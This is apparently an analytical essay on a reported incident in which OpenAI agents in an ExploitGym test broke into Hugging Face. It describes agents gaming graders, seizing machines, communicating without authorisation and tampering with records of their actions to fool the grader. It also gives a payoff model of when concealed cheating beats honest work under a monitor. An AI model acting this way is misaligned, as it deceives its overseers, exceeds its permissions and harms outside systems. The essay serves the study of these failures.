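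In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes training tasks in which such behaviour earned reward. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing tool, copied the original and received the reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded too. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model.

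The selected-function account therefore gives a better forecast than ExploitGym's code. Training had kept a habit of looking for a way around a barrier when the proper tools didn't work, and ExploitGym put thousands of agents in that position. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

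The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI says only that rewarding these exploits may have contributed to what happened in July, and it reports no comparison with a model trained on repaired tasks. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Some of the behaviour may not have come from flaws, since OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

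The agents' immediate circumstances also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate of these attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software.

### Does training on reward make a system want reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that training a system on reward doesn't by itself make the system want reward. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short post about Dennett's stances, explains the argument as a warning against mixing the design stance with the intentional stance. From the design stance, we can say that training shaped an agent to follow policies that earn high reward. Whether the agent has reward as its goal, or any goal at all, is a question for the intentional stance. It may, but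 that doesn't follow from how it was trained. The sorting model, for example, could learn to write memorising programs without any idea what a reward is.

Others think training does tend to produce systems that seek reward or high scores. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Højmark and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 model, during a training run without safety training, increasingly put the grader's judgement ahead of what developers or users wanted. The paper also discusses an Anthropic model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained on exploitable environments. When a visible grader rewarded answering harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse, it answered 0.7 percent of them before that training and 29 percent afterwards.

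A system that aims for high scores behaves like one that aims to do the task properly as long as the grader rewards proper work. In ExploitGym the two could behave differently, because agents with impossible tasks could not pass by following the instructions. METR's records are therefore useful evidence, and several details in them suggest that the agents were concerned with scores. The agents already had the flags but kept going because they expected the grader to reject those flags. At least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, they meant to fool the grader rather than people.

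The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning, although a grader that read their records might have seen it too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training could explain this, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise a model's private reasoning. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the agents got their idea of the grader from the ExploitGym paper.

Other details fit less well with a desire for high scores. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn about the grader. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a calculated flag, so they had little to lose by helping, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face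 would be useful. This behaviour looks more like a set of habits, such as probing systems and joining in with other agents, than a plan to maximise anything.

The investigators' sample also limits what we can infer. They studied agents that had used the message board, which most agents never did. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", only 6 percent used the board. The agents that looked for ways around the test may have cared more about their scores than the rest.

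METR's evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that these agents were simply trying to follow their instructions, and moderately supports the idea that many of them wanted to pass. It hardly counts against Turner, who could accept that these agents sought high scores and still deny that training on reward always has this result. It also doesn't show whether the agents valued passing for its own sake or because they thought passing was the assignment.

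A better test would be to tell new copies of the model that the grader accepts any correct flag. Copies that want to pass should then submit the calculated flag at once. If they kept probing other systems instead, habit would explain their behavior better than a desire to pass. But OpenAI no longer lets even its own researchers use the research model, so this test would have to use a different one.

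### When cheating pays better than honest work

We can ask which behaviour training favours without settling what the agents wanted. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, treats training as a form of natural selection and compares the average payoffs of honest work, open cheating and concealed cheating. A success that goes unpunished earns 1. Honest work costs e in effort, and a share w of the tasks that look alike to the agent are impossible. Cheating costs k, and hiding it costs a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K, and an agent that is caught loses its reward. The average payoffs are:

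- honest work: (1 − w)(1 − e)
- open cheating: 1 − d_O − k
- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealed cheating pays better than open cheating if d_O − d_K > c, which means that hiding costs less than the punishment it avoids. It also pays better than honest work if

1 − d_K − c − k > (1 − w)(1 − e)

In this invented example, honest effort lowers the payoff by 0.2, cheating lowers it by 0.05 and hiding the cheating lowers it by another 0.05. The monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating. The table gives the payoffs for four values of w. Of ExploitGym's tasks, 22 percent had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 35 percent is the midpoint of its creators' estimate of the share that are impossible.

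| Share of impossible tasks | Honest work | Open cheating | Concealed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 22% | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 35% | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Concealed cheating becomes the agent's best choice once more than 25 percent of the tasks are impossible. An agent that could recognise the impossible tasks would cheat only on those, because honest work on them gets no reward. To remove that incentive, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 percent of concealed cheating, or the developer would have to give a reward of more than 0.6 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI has announced graders that reward such reports, and Hochberg considers this essentially the same remedy.

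The model assumes that the drawbacks of cheating and hiding count in training, that the monitor never flags an honest agent, and that the agent has learned how common impossible tasks are. It also assumes that the agent tries every option at least occasionally. In the simplest version, what the agent learns about one kind of task doesn't affect how it handles another. Real networks don't work like this. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, cheating spread to sabotage.

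OpenAI may not have trained the July agents with a penalty like the one in Hochberg's model. Hochberg says the incident does not establish that training against a monitor taught the agents to conceal cheating, and notes that OpenAI leaves the reward in place when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt. Without a penalty, open cheating in the example earns 0.95 on every task and beats honest work even when all the tasks are possible. Hochberg's model is therefore more useful as a warning about how developers might respond to the break-in than as an explanation of it.

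Baum and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from similar reasoning. They argue that training by reward can teach a rule only as a penalty, and that an agent will break the rule when the gain outweighs the penalty, much as a driver in a hurry may risk a speeding fine. They conclude that an agent that complies only when it expects to be caught isn't malfunctioning, because the training is "working as built". On their reading, the July agents knew that the attack was outside their task and sometimes called it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

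That is close to saying that the implemented design of training is the real design. But no one has measured the price. Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part. Baum and colleagues could say that the price was higher for those agents, but if the only evidence of the price is what an agent did, the theory can't predict what agents will do, because it fits every outcome. Their argument is stronger as a claim about what training tends to favour, and they say that it doesn't determine what any particular model will do.

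### A foreseeable result

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

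In its technical report, OpenAI instead blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent agents, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. But its own timeline partly supports California. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the software service to communicate and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused the service to fail, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, the day before agents set up the message board that they used in the attack.

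How foreseeable the break-in was depends on how specifically we describe it. By July 7, OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agents would again try to get past their restrictions. It had much less reason to expect that hundreds of them would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that didn't exist. Agents in training runs had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, so even the choice of target had a precedent. But it's unclear from OpenAI's account whether anyone at the company knew this before July, and if no one did, it couldn't have helped them predict the break-in.

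Whether a behaviour was foreseeable is a separate question from whether it was designed or accidental. Design depends on what someone intended or what training selected, while foreseeability depends on what people knew or could have found out. For example, training selected for box surfing in hide-and-seek although nobody foresaw it, whereas a mechanic could have predicted the accidental failure of a worn brake. A behaviour can also become foreseeable without any change in the system, as the July attack did when OpenAI's staff saw what its agents had done in May and June.

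Foreseeability matters to the lawsuit because it can make a company responsible for something that nobody intended. In the complaint, as Boone quotes it, California judges OpenAI's models by the intended design when it says they "fail to follow instructions" and "cheat on tasks". But it accuses OpenAI on the basis of what the company knew and which safeguards it left out, so it could win even if Baum and colleagues are right that the agents did what training had built them to do.
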